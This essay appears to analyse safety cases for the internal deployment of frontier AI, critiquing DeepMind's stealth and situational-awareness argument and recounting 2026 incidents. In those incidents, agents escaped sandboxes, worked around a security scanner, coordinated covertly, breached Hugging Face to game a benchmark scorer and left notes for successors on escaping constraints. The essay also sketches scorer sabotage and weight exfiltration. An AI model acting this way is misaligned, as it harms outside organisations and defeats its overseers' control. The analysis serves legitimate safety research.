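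This reply is strong against worries about human misuse but much weaker against worries about misbehaviour by the model, because a company with a few thousand employees may run tens of thousands of agents. The post describes such agents as having the broad access of insiders and, like outsiders, outnumbering the people who guard against them. Dismissal also works differently. A commenter compares a hundred developers with a hundred copies of one agent. The company can dismiss a developer who keeps pushing insecure code and lose about 1% of the team, but a problem in the shared model affects all hundred agents.

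Even the number of people included in an internal deployment can be uncertain. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether DeepMind's phrase "internal deployment" includes the rest of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

The Future of Life Institute's survey shows why one shouldn't take the logging for granted. xAI answered that it logged all internal inputs and outputs and kept them for at least 30 days, but it did not select the option of analysing them for abnormal activity. It also reported no formal risk management requirements for internal deployments. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI selected both logging and analysis, along with live monitoring and time-limited access to helpful-only models. These are the companies' own answers from July 2025, so they may be out of date or too generous. OpenAI, for example,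 now says it monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

Good monitoring may well make internal use safe enough. But to rely on it, a developer has to describe what it monitors, how quickly someone responds and how often the monitors miss things, which amounts to writing the separate safety argument.

Another objection is that release exposes a model to far more misuse. METR concedes in a footnote that testing before release can prevent many harms, including cybercrime through a developer's public interface and the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic acted on a similar view when it let its staff use Mythos Preview but decided against making the model generally available, because the public could have used it to find and exploit software vulnerabilities.

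Internal use probably did carry less risk of that harm. But the objection only shows that the two settings have different risks. Releasing a model to the public makes it more likely that somebody will misuse it for cybercrime, but doesn't reduce the chance that an internal agent will tamper with training code. A developer has to argue about each harm separately, so it can't offset one risk against the other. If anything, Mythos Preview illustrates the first premise, since Anthropic thought a model could be acceptable for its staff but not for the public.

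*Beware delaying public deployment* also questions whether holding models back reduces misuse in the long run. Its author tentatively thinks that delay helps in the near term, has unclear effects over the next one to five years and is probably harmful after that, partly because public use teaches society about the risks and gives defenders better tools. This would be a reason to release models earlier, not to trust internal use.

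### Harm before release, or without it

Unreleased models can harm people outside the company that built them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that a model causing harm during internal use is like a new airplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers. The comparison fits because OpenAI's models had just broken into Hugging Face, a company that had nothing to do with the test they were taking. The trucks in the first section's arena analogy can't hurt outsiders because they never leave the arena, but many internal models have a network connection and are contained by other software.

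A model might also never be released. According to Exame, people at OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing in November whether to keep future frontier models inside the laboratories, among other options. Neither company had decided to do this for its whole next generation. If one did, a safety process that runs its main checks at release would never run them on those models.

Someone who accepts all this could still doubt that internal deployment would do as much harm as a dangerous public release. *Beware delaying public deployment* grants that a model would need more capability to take over the world from inside a company than after a typical public release, but argues that the important step may come earlier, when a misaligned model that automates AI research shapes the aims of its successor. By the time anyone reviewed the successor for release, it might be too capable to stop.

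That scenario depends on several uncertain steps, including a model that can do most AI research and is misaligned without anyone noticing. The premise doesn't depend on the scenario, because a stolen copy of the weights or an intrusion at another company could be severe enough without a model taking over anything.

### The weak conclusion and the strong one

People who accept all four premises can still disagree about what a developer must do. The weak conclusion is that internal use needs its own branch in the safety case, with new claims and evidence wherever the setting matters. The strong conclusion is that nobody may use the model internally until someone with authority has accepted that branch.

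The weak conclusion rests mainly on the first two premises. If a safety argument covers only its stated context, and internal use differs in features on which the argument depends, then the argument doesn't cover internal use. The premise about higher risk is needed because, if every difference made internal use safer, the developer could argue in a one-line branch that the public version is safe and internal use is safer still. The premise about severe harm explains why the branch is worth writing.

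The branch can be fairly short if it covers only the risk that internal use adds, as Delaney and colleagues propose. The argument for release then still serves as the baseline.

The strong conclusion needs all four premises and further support, including a reason why stopping later would be too late. OpenAI has withdrawn an internal model after problems appeared, and for many tasks this may be enough. If a model drafts bad documents, the company can stop using it and correct them. But it can't recall a stolen copy of the weights, and it may not find every change that a model made to training data. The case for waiting to deploy is therefore much stronger for a model that can alter training or oversight than for one that drafts documents.

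The strong conclusion also requires that developers can gather enough evidence before internal use begins, and this is its most vulnerable premise. Internal use reveals faults that tests miss. In a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*, OpenAI said it wanted to "narrow the gap between evaluation and deployment" after one of its models repeatedly looked for ways around its restrictions during internal use. AI Frontiers likewise welcomes the months that models spend inside companies for testing and refinement, and suggests that defenders could use the time to prepare. In the discussion under the post *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, a reader offers the analogy of an airplane, which eventually has to fly as a whole and can then damage its surroundings.

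If only unrestricted use could provide the evidence, the strong conclusion would amount to a permanent ban, because developers would need permission to gather the evidence required for permission. Limited use, with few users and narrow permissions, would avoid this, and a later section describes how it might work. *Beware delaying public deployment* also accepts that internal use helps a developer assess alignment, but would prefer the first uses to be in settings with lower stakes than AI research. In a footnote, it proposes that companies publicly release models that can nearly or fully automate AI research before using them for that research. This would reverse the usual order and give the developer far more evidence about the model before the most sensitive internal work began, but it would also expose everyone else to the model first.

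Another objection is that waiting delays research, including safety research. Researchers can't do much to study how a new model deceives its overseers without access to the model. The best evidence for this objection comes from OpenAI. Help Net Security reports that after the July incident, OpenAI paused many research workloads until it could move them to more secure environments, and that the new standards required substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays to frontier research.

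OpenAI responded by giving safety and alignment work priority in the move. That seems better than exempting safety work altogether. Safety researchers often need helpful-only versions of a model and access to its internals, so an exemption would remove the check from some of the most sensitive uses.

Published proposals fall at different points between the two conclusions. METR wants dangerous-capability tests before widespread internal use, and Stix and colleagues want tests for scheming before any internal use. Delaney and colleagues are closer to the weak conclusion. If a change significantly invalidates the existing safety case, their template gives the developer 14 days to provide a comprehensive update, without requiring it to stop using the model in the meantime. By comparison, Anthropic had Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before its announcement.

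Developers have introduced their own reviews before internal use. Anthropic carried out a new 24-hour alignment review before using Mythos Preview more widely as an internal agent, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. OpenAI also requires a safety review before internal deployment. These reviews come before the use, as the strong conclusion requires, but passing a review is a lower standard than having someone accept a complete safety argument. A day is about 2% of Mythos Preview's six-week internal period, so a developer could spend several times as long on the review without losing much of that period.

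Requiring a safety argument before public release but not before internal use may be the worst arrangement. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that this widens the gap between internal and public models, because employees keep building on a model while the public waits. The longer a developer spends strengthening the argument for release, the longer its employees use the model in ways the argument doesn't cover.

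## How internal use can cause severe harm, and what has happened so far

A model that employees use without an adequate safety argument can do harm in two ways. It can cause damage itself, for example by breaking into another company's systems. It can also weaken the developer's defences, so that a later model causes damage that those defences would have stopped. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Stephen Barrett and colleagues call the first a harm-materialisation pathway and the second a precursor pathway.

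Both can happen without bad intent. A misaligned model might deliberately weaken a monitor, or staff might come to rely on AI so heavily that nobody notices when the monitor stops working. An agent might damage an outside system because its aims are wrong, or because an employee gave it far more access than the task needed.

A precursor pathway produces no visible harm until a later model exploits it. A developer with no recorded incidents may therefore have weaker defences than it had a year earlier.

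DeepMind had not said how bad harm must be to count as "severe", so Barrett and colleagues chose their own threshold: a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills at least 100 people or causes thousands of casualties. None of the 2026 incidents described below is known to have come near that threshold, but they are evidence of how such harm could begin.

| Pathway | Precursor or direct harm | Possible without a misaligned model? | In the 2026 incidents |
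|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised action on outside systems | Direct | Yes, after an employee's mistake | Documented, in tests and training |
| Damage to the code, data or tests used for later models | Precursor | Yes, through an ordinary error | Partly documented |
| Theft or escape of model weights | Direct | Yes, since a person can steal them | No known case |
| Misuse by an insider | Either | Yes | No known case |
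| Loss of human understanding | Precursor | Yes | Some signs, no known severe harm |

### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues apply their test of means, motive and opportunity to both models and employees. In both cases, they worry about sabotage of the company's AI research, catastrophic misuse such as a large cyberattack, and the removal of a model's weights.

A developer could rule out deliberate harm by proving that a model lacks any one of means, motive and opportunity. Because no such proof is available, Delaney and colleagues want evidence on all three, so that the argument survives if one part fails. Controls that limit opportunity can fail in unforeseen ways, so the developer should keep testing them by attacking them. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the long run, because a capable model with wide access will have the means and opportunity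 anyway. But motive is hard to measure, because models sometimes pretend to be aligned.

They would count egregious misbehaviour by one company's model as evidence about every company's models, since it shows how difficult alignment is in general. Anthropic and Google would therefore have to explain why incidents like OpenAI's in July 2026 would not happen to them.

Delaney and colleagues deliberately exclude failures that nobody intended, such as a model writing incorrect code because the task was too hard for it. This keeps the subject manageable, but a developer who used only their scheme could miss unintended failures, which include some of the most expensive in computing.

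### Severe harm without stealth or intent

DeepMind based its safety case on the claim that employees under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm. It inferred that a misaligned model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause such harm. Barrett and colleagues cite two accidents in response.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Barrett and colleagues put the estimated losses in Britain alone at $2 billion or more, citing an article whose headline says "up to £2.3bn". On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Both companies had privileged access to live systems, and their ordinary checks failed to stop a bad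 change that nobody was trying to hide.

The CrowdStrike case is much stronger than the Knight Capital case, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Both cases were accidents, while DeepMind was writing about deliberate sabotage, so they don't prove that a saboteur could do the same on purpose. A saboteur has to find a harmful change and get it approved. But the change could look just like an honest mistake, and a review process that misses honest mistakes of this size can't be relied on to catch sabotage.

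Barrett and colleagues describe how an internal model could cause a similar failure with only the ability to write and modify code. In their scenario, an engineer lets a coding agent change the settings of a live service. The agent submits the change with a plausible summary, the automated checks pass, and a reviewer approves it without seeing that it makes an outage more likely. When demand next varies, the service collapses and takes down customers such as airlines and payment processors.

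How much harm internal use can cause depends on what else the developer runs. Google maintains Chrome and Android, each with about 3.8 billion users according to the review, so a harmful change to either could reach a large part of the world. A company that only trains models and sells access to them has fewer ways for harm to spread so widely.

### Unauthorised action on outside systems

In this pathway, an agent has a difficult task and some connection, intended or not, to the outside world. When the agent meets an obstacle, it looks for a way around it and finds a weakness in its environment. It then uses someone else's system to continue the task. If the developer notices late, the owner of that system has already been harmed.

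In April 2026 Barrett and colleagues described a scenario that begins with an employee's mistake. A safety researcher runs a test in a badly configured sandbox, with a privileged account and open internet access. The agent collects credentials and sets itself up on a computer outside the company, where its overseers can't reach it. It needs skill in cybersecurity and long-range planning to do this. Stealth would help but isn't necessary. They rated the scenario moderately plausible unless the developer added further defences. Less than three months later, much of it happened at OpenAI, though OpenAI had meant to keep its agents off the internet.

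### The model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI had an earlier warning from a different model, the one behind the Erdős disproof. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed how that model had misbehaved before the company paused internal use of it. The model could work for very long periods without help, and it often kept trying where earlier models had stopped and returned to the user.

In one case, the model was training a small language model as part of a public speed competition. OpenAI's staff had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the competition's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the competition's instructions. Its sandbox was supposed to block outside access, and the model spent about an hour finding a way through.

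This may have started as confusion between two instructions. The sandbox should have resolved that confusion, but the model treated it as another obstacle. In another task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the company's evaluation system. When a security scanner blocked it, the model worked around the scanner and said so openly, both to the user and in its reasoning.

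The consequences were small, but they could not be undone. OpenAI quickly took the GitHub post down, but other competitors had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. One was by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which was working on the same competition for another company and credited OpenAI's model.

OpenAI investigated this itself and names no outside investigator. It also doesn't say how many employees used the model or how often the model misbehaved. Transformer calculates that at least ten weeks passed between the GitHub post and its disclosure, and points out that OpenAI praised the model's mathematics during that time without mentioning misalignment.

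### The Hugging Face breach

The most serious incident began in early July, when OpenAI tested the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents with tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Most of the trouble came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release and that only a few of its staff used. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI also sold to the public, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

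OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone, but the agents found they could leave messages for each other in a shared software service. From the evening of 8 July until 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

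According to the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for its cloud, code and messaging systems. They got from a single machine to administrator-level access in several computer clusters in less than 13 hours. The agents broke into a customer's application on another cloud platform, Modal, and used it to launch part of the attack. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data or products.

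The agents were trying to pass the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever correctly solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. METR found that within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the required strings without doing the tasks. They expected the automated scorer to check their methods as well, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

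Some agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside their task, but attacked it anyway. In Delaney and colleagues' terms, they had the means and an opportunity that OpenAI had not intended to give them. Their motive was to complete the assigned task, a motive that employees give agents every day. A developer who looked only for hostile or power-seeking motives would have missed it.

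Barrett and colleagues had also anticipated the communication between agents. They warned that if many copies of a model, each with limited access, could communicate, the copies might together have something close to an administrator's access to the whole network. They did not know whether any copies could communicate in this way.

### Two months of warnings

On 12 May, an agent in a training run used the shared service to leave the first note for other agents. By 26 May, agents had used the service to reach the internet, and around then an internal team noticed some of the activity. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an evaluation whose agents were passing messages through the service, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

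The service failed under the load on 4 July. Responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it. They removed that access and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the agents were exchanging messages again a day later.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to the breach on 20 July and announced the connection on 21 July.

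Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. People at the company had seen the agents' messages twice before the attack, so detection was only part of the failure. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. A safety argument that relies on monitoring therefore also has to show that alerts reach someone who can interpret them and has the authority to stop the work.

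### Who investigated

OpenAI investigated the breach with outside advisers, including CrowdStrike. Separately, two METR employees and one researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI, spent six days at OpenAI. They read the agents' messages and studied about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

The investigators' independence had limits. OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could redact non-public information, though METR states that no redactions were important to its conclusions except those marked in the text. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It also admits that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting, though it stands by its conclusions.

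The investigation's scope matters more than the money, because the investigators studied how the agents behaved and why, but not how far the break-in went or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. Outsiders have therefore examined the number of agents and their apparent motives, but the list of what the agents reached inside Hugging Face comes from OpenAI, which also worked with Hugging Face on the response.

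### Other escapes

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The training-run escape at OpenAI followed on 20 September. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies. These incidents make it hard to attribute the Hugging Face breach to one company's bad luck, although probably few of them were on the same scale.

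### Damage to the code, data and tests used for later models

When a developer uses its current model to build the next one, the current model's mistakes can carry over. Suppose an employee asks the model to write or clean up a component, such as a monitor, a set of training data or the scorer for a safety test. The model introduces a flaw, and a reviewer approves the work because the change is small and everything still runs. Months later, the developer uses that component to train or judge a new model and, because of the flaw, gives the new model more access than it should have.

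Barrett and colleagues give the example of a change to how a safety test is scored, and invented numbers can illustrate how small that change could be. Suppose a test has 400 tasks, each of which gives a model a chance to sabotage some code. A grader scores every attempt from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 or more counts as successful sabotage. If a model succeeds on 10% of the tasks, the developer requires a person to approve every change the model makes to monitoring code.

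The current model succeeds on 20 tasks, or 5%. While cleaning up the scorer, it raises the success threshold from 50 to 60 and gives the reasonable explanation that graders often disagree about attempts that score in the fifties. Nobody objects to the change, which lowers the model's own result from 5% to 4%.

The next model scores 50 or more on 46 tasks (11.5%) and 60 or more on 38 (9.5%). The rule would have applied under the old threshold of 50, but it doesn't apply under the new threshold of 60, so the developer lets the model change monitoring code without approval.

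No harm has happened yet. Harm would also require the new model to be misaligned or somebody to misuse it. But the developer has lost a safeguard without deciding to give it up. The safety case still contains a claim that the model is poor at sabotage and a test result that seems to support it. The argument linking the two fails because it wrongly assumes that a "success" still means what it meant when the developer set the limit.

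The developer would have found the problem only by scoring the new model's attempts under both thresholds, and would have done that only if someone had remembered that the threshold had changed. Running the new scorer on the current model would not have exposed the problem, because a drop of one percentage point looks harmless.

The same thing could happen if the current model were well-meaning but wrong about the graders. Barrett and colleagues think a model would probably need to understand its situation to do it deliberately, but generally wouldn't need stealth, because people can't carefully check the volume of code that models produce. They rate the plausibility of such deliberate damage as low to moderate but rising. Like their other ratings, this is a judgement by six reviewers that grew out of brainstorming and isn't based on frequency data.

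Nobody has documented the full sequence, but parts of it have happened. During the July tests, an agent replaced a trusted test image (a packaged copy of the software that a test runs on) in OpenAI's storage with a version it controlled. It did this to get an easier target for its own task. OpenAI confirmed the substitution in its technical report but found no evidence that any other test loaded the altered image. If one had, its result could have been worthless.

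A later event on OpenAI's systems comes closest to a precursor pathway. On 19 July, agents from a different internal model, in a separate run, found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. This matches the theory, except that it took days rather than the months or years Barrett and colleagues expected. There is no sign that the earlier agents had planned to help a later model.

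According to Transformer, Reuters has reported a case that looks more deliberate, in which an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's constraints. If this account is right, the notes are the best public evidence of a model trying to influence its successors, though it is difficult to establish what a model meant by such notes.

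Training can also produce bad behaviour that nobody planned. OpenAI found that, during a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face breach, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat. Training rewarded this, which may have made the model more likely to do the same in its cyber tests.

People can also cause this kind of damage. Delaney and colleagues count at least two occasions on which Anthropic accidentally trained models against their own written reasoning, affecting Claude Mythos Preview and two other models. Such training could teach a model to write harmless-looking reasoning, which would be less useful to a monitor. Anthropic said it was uncertain how much the Mythos Preview accident had affected the final model's reasoning.

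### Theft or escape of model weights

Someone who stole a model's weights could train away its refusals and run it without monitoring. The thief might be an employee working with a foreign government, or the model might copy its own weights.

Barrett and colleagues describe how a model could cause severe harm in stages. It first learns how the company's systems fit together while doing ordinary work. It then combines steps that each look innocent, such as reading a file or changing a setting, until it has access that nobody meant to give it. With that access, it disables a safeguard or sends its weights to a computer outside the company. Once somebody runs the copy there, the developer can't shut it down.

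None of the 2026 incidents is known to be a case of this, but some of the stages have now happened. In July, OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters and reached credentials for its cloud systems. They also ran programs on outside computers and used an outside account to store files. After the breach, OpenAI moved the weights of the models involved into restricted storage.

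Copying its own weights and running elsewhere would still be much harder for a frontier model than storing files in someone's account, because the copy would need a great deal of computing hardware that somebody would have to pay for or fail to notice. Human thieves backed by a government would find this easier, so theft by people may be the more immediate danger.

### Misuse by an insider

In the simplest case, an employee asks a helpful-only model for help with something the public version would refuse, such as planning a cyberattack, and the model complies. If the company keeps logs but nobody reads them in time, the employee can carry out the attack elsewhere. An employee could also secretly alter a model. If later models inherited the change, this kind of misuse would be a precursor pathway.

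Delaney and colleagues judge an insider's means by how much more the person can do with the internal model than with a product anyone can buy. Evidence of motive comes from vetting and security violations, and evidence of opportunity comes from records of who has access to which model. Transformer describes misuse by insiders as one of the biggest worries about internal deployment. It adds that an insider might get a well-behaved model to help them, for example by handing over its weights, but gives no example of anyone doing so.

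The lack of public cases is weak evidence that the risk is small. A company has little reason to announce that an employee misused its most powerful model. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers report on insider threats to regulators in confidence, because the details could help others do the same. If companies follow that advice, the public might not hear of a case even when it is properly reported.

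An incident could also combine misuse with misalignment. Barrett and colleagues point out that DeepMind's framework treats the two as separate risks and leaves out the combination. An employee might ask an agent for something mildly improper, and the agent might go much further than the employee intended. A safety argument about misuse that relies on the agent behaving well would then fail, as would one about misalignment that relies on the employee behaving well.

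### Loss of human understanding

Over-reliance can develop without a misaligned model or a malicious employee. In the process Barrett and colleagues describe, a team first uses AI for low-risk work such as documentation and unit tests. The model does well, so the team gives it harder tasks and checks its work less. Eventually the model writes most of the software, and the people nominally in charge no longer understand their own systems well enough to recognise or fix faults.

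At that point even a perfectly aligned model is a problem, because the company has lost practical control of its own work. Nobody notices when the model misunderstands a request, and if a later model is misaligned, the people responsible for overseeing it are no longer able to. Barrett and colleagues call these scenarios "highly plausible" without robust oversight, and rate them much more plausible than deliberate sabotage. They base this on how organisations in other industries have drifted into failure, including some with decades of experience in managing danger.

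The conditions are present at Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code and people supervise it. But the share of code a model writes doesn't show how well people understand the result. An engineer who closely directs a coding agent may know the system better than one who copied old code by hand. A more direct test would be to ask staff to explain a component a model wrote, or to repair it without the model's help. Anthropic's published figures on code and delegation don't measure whether staff can do this.

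The Hugging Face investigation is a small example of people relying on AI to oversee AI. METR's three investigators had over a thousand extremely long transcripts and could not read them all, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that METR itself describes as often unreliable. They did this knowingly and reported it. Even so, these specialists had to rely on AI to understand one week of AI misbehaviour, and a developer's own staff face the same problem every week.

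### Tests, training and employees' work

The break-ins to outside systems described here happened during tests or training. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and an earlier OpenAI model posted to GitHub during another. Anthropic's breaches also happened during evaluations, and the September escape happened during a training run. Someone could fairly object that these incidents don't show how an agent behaves when an engineer asks it to fix a bug.

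The objection has some force because OpenAI had deliberately turned off safeguards, many of the tasks were impossible, and the agents that caused most of the trouble used an enormous amount of computation. OpenAI maintains in its technical report that its production guardrails would have classified the incident as unsafe. That may be true, but METR and Redwood did not assess the safeguards, so for now OpenAI is the only source for the claim.

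Several of these conditions also occur at work. Employees unknowingly give agents impossible tasks, such as retrieving a file that no longer exists, and may run an agent for days. An agent at work also often starts with legitimate access to the code and systems that the agents in the July tests had to break into.

The best evidence from employees' work comes from the model that OpenAI paused. To test its new safeguards, OpenAI replayed situations from internal deployment in which the model had pursued misaligned actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model found that a resource had disappeared, began exploring other machines, and tried but failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission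 to stop, but the command never ran.

Models have taken unauthorised actions while working for employees, but the known harm to outsiders came from tests and training. We can't tell from a handful of cases whether the model misbehaved rarely or often, because we don't know how many sessions OpenAI's employees ran.

The two settings also overlap. The agents in the July tests communicated through a software service that training runs also used, and had learned some of their habits in training. By 19 July, agents had taken over a cluster that other research depended on. A safety argument that covered only employees' work would have left out the service through which the agents escaped.

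## Whether published safety cases define the internal context

Nobody can tell that a safety argument leaves out a shared service unless its author has stated what the argument covers. Early writers on AI safety cases focused on models that companies release to the public and hardly discussed internal use. Google DeepMind's May 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro does concern internal deployment, but it shows that naming the context isn't enough, because the argument depends on details of the deployment that DeepMind left out.

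### Half a footnote

Buhl and colleagues define deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks, which is broad enough to include internal use. In the same footnote, they write that they "primarily had in mind internal deployment", although safety cases could inform internal deployment decisions too. The sentence only makes sense if the first "internal" is a slip for "external". Their worked example, a model open to anyone with a free account, also suggests that they meant external deployment.

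The paper gives internal use about half a footnote, which weakens its account of the operating context. It defines the context as roughly the setting in which people use the model, and the two key elements it names are who can access the model and in what ways. Those questions suit a public chatbot, but a safety case for an agent inside a company also has to cover what the model itself can access. A developer could answer both of the paper's questions ("500 engineers, through our coding tool") without revealing that the agent can change training code.

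Their rule for when a safety case expires has a similar gap. The example includes a buffer for improvements to the model, which covers a year's expected progress in prompting and scaffolding (the software that turns a model into an agent), plus further training that uses over 10% of the original computing power. Once the model exceeds the buffer, the developer must write a new case. The rule is usefully specific, but giving the same model access to another company system would not require a new case.

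### DeepMind's argument

DeepMind's case appears in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Mary Phuong and colleagues. Barrett and colleagues set out its reasoning and criticise it in their external review. DeepMind wanted to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, even if it was misaligned. With this kind of argument, the developer does not have to prove that the model's aims are good, which is much harder.

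The argument uses two capabilities. Stealth is the ability to act against the overseers' wishes without their noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is working, together with the ability to use that knowledge and look for more. The reasoning runs:

1. To cause severe harm in this deployment, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness.
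2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth, or it lacks basic situational awareness.
3. Therefore Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm in this deployment.

The argument is logically valid. If severe harm requires both stealth and awareness, a model that lacks either one will not cause it, so DeepMind only has to show that one capability is missing. It tested for both, so if one set of tests is misleading, the argument could still rest on the other.

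The argument depends on the premise that harm requires both stealth and awareness. Barrett and colleagues argue that a model with stealth but no awareness could find the facts it needs in its prompt, and that a model with awareness but no stealth could persuade staff to relax their oversight. If either capability can be enough, the first premise weakens to H → (S ∨ A), and DeepMind has to show that the model lacks both. The reviewers recommend restructuring the argument this way. The revised argument would still not cover harm that needs neither capability, such as an outage caused by a faulty change that looks plausible.

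### Sixteen tests

DeepMind supported the second premise with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model has to find an opportunity for subversion, take it and remove the traces. In another, it has to phrase prohibited content so that a monitoring system misses it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on both, and the reviewers consider these results the best evidence in the stealth half of the case. It also did poorly on a long task that required strategic rule-breaking, but a model could fail that task because it plans badly.

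The remaining two stealth tests help DeepMind less. In one test, models tried to steer a person's decision and succeeded undetected 35–56% of the time. The reviewers count this result as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim in one appendix, but in another they treat the test as mostly about persuasion and barely relevant to stealth. They have similar doubts about a test involving patterns of oversight. In its paper, DeepMind also compares the model with people, but it had so few participants that it advises taking those baselines "with a pinch of salt".

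The reviewers count only about three distinct tests among the eleven awareness tests. In nine of them, the model must realise that it has to change a configuration file to complete its task. Of the other two, one involves repairing a broken tool and one involves finding information in logs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably do what these tests required. The reviewers note that a model could fail because it lacked persistence or used tools clumsily, even if it understood its situation.

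### What depends on "deployment Y"

The headline claim in DeepMind's diagram is about "AI model X in deployment Y", where X and Y are placeholders. DeepMind's evidence specifies X fairly well because it comes from particular versions of particular models, but DeepMind describes Y only as internal deployment.

DeepMind based the requirement of "top human-level" stealth on an analogy with the ordinary oversight of employees, so the stealth a model needs depends on how closely people watch it. The first premise can therefore be true of one deployment and false of another.

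Suppose two engineers use the same model. One reads every change the agent proposes, so a harmful change would have to look innocent to an expert. The other turns off the confirmation prompts and leaves the agent to adjust a live service overnight with nobody watching, so the agent would not need to hide its actions until the damage was done. Both cases are internal deployment and the model's test scores are the same, but DeepMind's argument, which might hold for the first engineer, fails for the second.

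The deployment also affects what the model can do. Barrett and colleagues point out that prompts, stored memory and tool output can give a model awareness that it lacked in a short test. Combining steps that each look harmless also gives an agent stealth that the model alone may not have. As employees add tools and reduce supervision, the agent can do more harm and needs less stealth to do it. DeepMind's tests would detect neither change, because they cover only the language model, which is one of eleven components in the reviewers' model of such a deployment.

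DeepMind seems to have intended its safety case to rely heavily on oversight. Its paper mostly discusses severe harm through scheming, but the headline claim covers severe harm of any kind from a misaligned model. The reviewers asked about this before they started, and they understand that DeepMind chose the broader wording deliberately because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The broader claim needs a description of the oversight more than a claim about scheming alone would.

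The evidence for the oversight premise is thin. In its diagram, DeepMind promises "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph, which they call an intuitive analogy. The analogy holds only if ordinary oversight has prevented severe harm by insiders, companies will watch AI agents at least as closely as employees, and agents resemble people in the ways that matter for oversight.

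The reviewers cite counterexamples to the claim about insiders, including the accidents at CrowdStrike and Knight Capital and the case of Société Générale, the French bank where a trader hid enormous unauthorised bets. The Société Générale case is closer to what DeepMind had in mind because the trader acted deliberately, but it is weaker evidence that harm doesn't require stealth because he had to conceal what he was doing.

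The Hugging Face breach shows that oversight can fail even when the activity is visible, since OpenAI's staff had seen the agents' messages before the attack. It doesn't refute DeepMind's premise, because the harm was far below any threshold for "severe" and OpenAI had reduced its safeguards for the test.

To support the awareness requirement, DeepMind cites two works as expert consensus that severe harm requires some situational awareness. But one of them, by Ngo and colleagues, also describes alignment failures that require none. One example is reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. The reviewers conclude that the literature shows awareness to be relevant to safety and a matter of degree, but doesn't show that "basic" awareness is the right minimum.

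### What the reviewers could not find

Six people each worked on the review about one day a week for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases. It aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible remaining doubt could change the conclusion. The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that they wouldn't all focus on the same ones. They then checked its scope and logic, modelled the system, worked out how harm could occur, weighed the evidence and wrote counter-cases against the most important steps.

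The reviewers had difficulty with the first of these checks because DeepMind doesn't specify which teams would use the model, for what tasks, with what permissions or with how much autonomy. It also doesn't say how many copies would run at once or what would happen when it updated the model. The reviewers had to infer that employees would use the model at all from DeepMind's concern about sabotage of its research and safety work.

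It is also unclear whether "internal" means DeepMind or all of Google. Even if it means only DeepMind, an agent available only to DeepMind's staff might reach Google's products, because the barriers between DeepMind's network and the rest of Google may be weaker than those between Google and the internet.

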